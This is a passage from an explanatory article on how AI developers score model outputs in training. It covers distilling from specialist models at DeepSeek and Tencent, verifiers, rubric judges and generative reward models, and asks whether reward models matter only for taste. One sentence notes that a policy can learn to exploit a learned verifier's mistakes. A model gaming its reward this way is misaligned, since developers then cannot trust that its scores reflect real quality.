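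### Keeping the rewards apart

Developers can also avoid mixing the rewards. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, each with rewards suited to its field, and then trained one student model to imitate them. The student writes a response, a relevant specialist supplies its own probabilities for each next word, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's. DeepSeek combined more than ten specialists this way. This method replaced an earlier stage that had mixed the rewards in a single round of reinforcement learning.

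Because the scores are never combined, nobody has to decide how many points of story quality are worth one correct proof, and a charming style can't offset a wrong answer in the scores. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each specialist.

Tencent used the method for a more specific reason. Training a model only on search tasks improved its search performance but lowered its results on most general tests, particularly in maths, science and logic. Tencent's researchers then continued the search training while having the model imitate four specialists in maths, coding, logic and science. The finished Yuanbao agent did better than the original model on a broad range of general tests and remained competitive at search.

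But separate specialists don't help when one response must be both true and well written. The specialist that writes explanations for children still needs a reward that weighs getting the year of the sinking right against the quality of the story.

### Are reward models needed only for taste?

The WorldPM researchers thought that reward models were now indispensable mainly for matters of taste. Their view is supported by how steadily tasks have moved to other kinds of scoring. Programs can now give partial credit as well as mark answers right or wrong. Moonshot gives it for reading text in an image, based on how many characters would have to change, and for counting objects, based on how far off the count is. Z.ai trains its model to make slides, a task that once seemed to need a designer's judgment, in an environment that renders each slide and checks its layout. DeepSeek has dropped scalar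 reward models even for tasks that rules can't score.

But many of the checks that replaced reward models are learned models too. Wu notes that people also call a reward model a verifier or an evaluator, depending on the context. StepFun's science verifiers and Tencent's matching models are trained to judge responses, and a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes as it can with any other learned score. Judging whether two answers mean the same thing differs from judging a story because there is usually a right answer, so developers can find and correct the verifier's errors, and more data of the right kind should keep helping.

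A rubric doesn't remove the learned judge either, since a model still has to apply the criteria. Rubric judging also takes a lot of computation. *AgentOmnia* reports that as this kind of training grows, generating the judgments becomes a main bottleneck.

The stronger objection to the claim is that answers that pass a check can still differ in quality. Two programs can pass the same tests even if one is readable and the other is a mess, and written criteria miss part of what people prefer even in maths and code. Moonshot therefore adds generative reward models on top of verified rewards for agents that write code, search the web or build things such as web pages. These models score qualities such as relevance, the right level of detail and how good the result looks. If all of these qualities count as taste, then taste is part of nearly every task and not a separate category.

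So the claim holds up better for scalar models trained on large numbers of human preference pairs than for learned judges in general. Developers are finding fewer uses for these scalar models, but they now use learned judges to grade math, science answers, search results and slides as well as stories. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended requests, including creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanations. Many responses to these requests contain facts that could be checked with a program or against a document, but a user who asks for advice also wants to know which facts matter.
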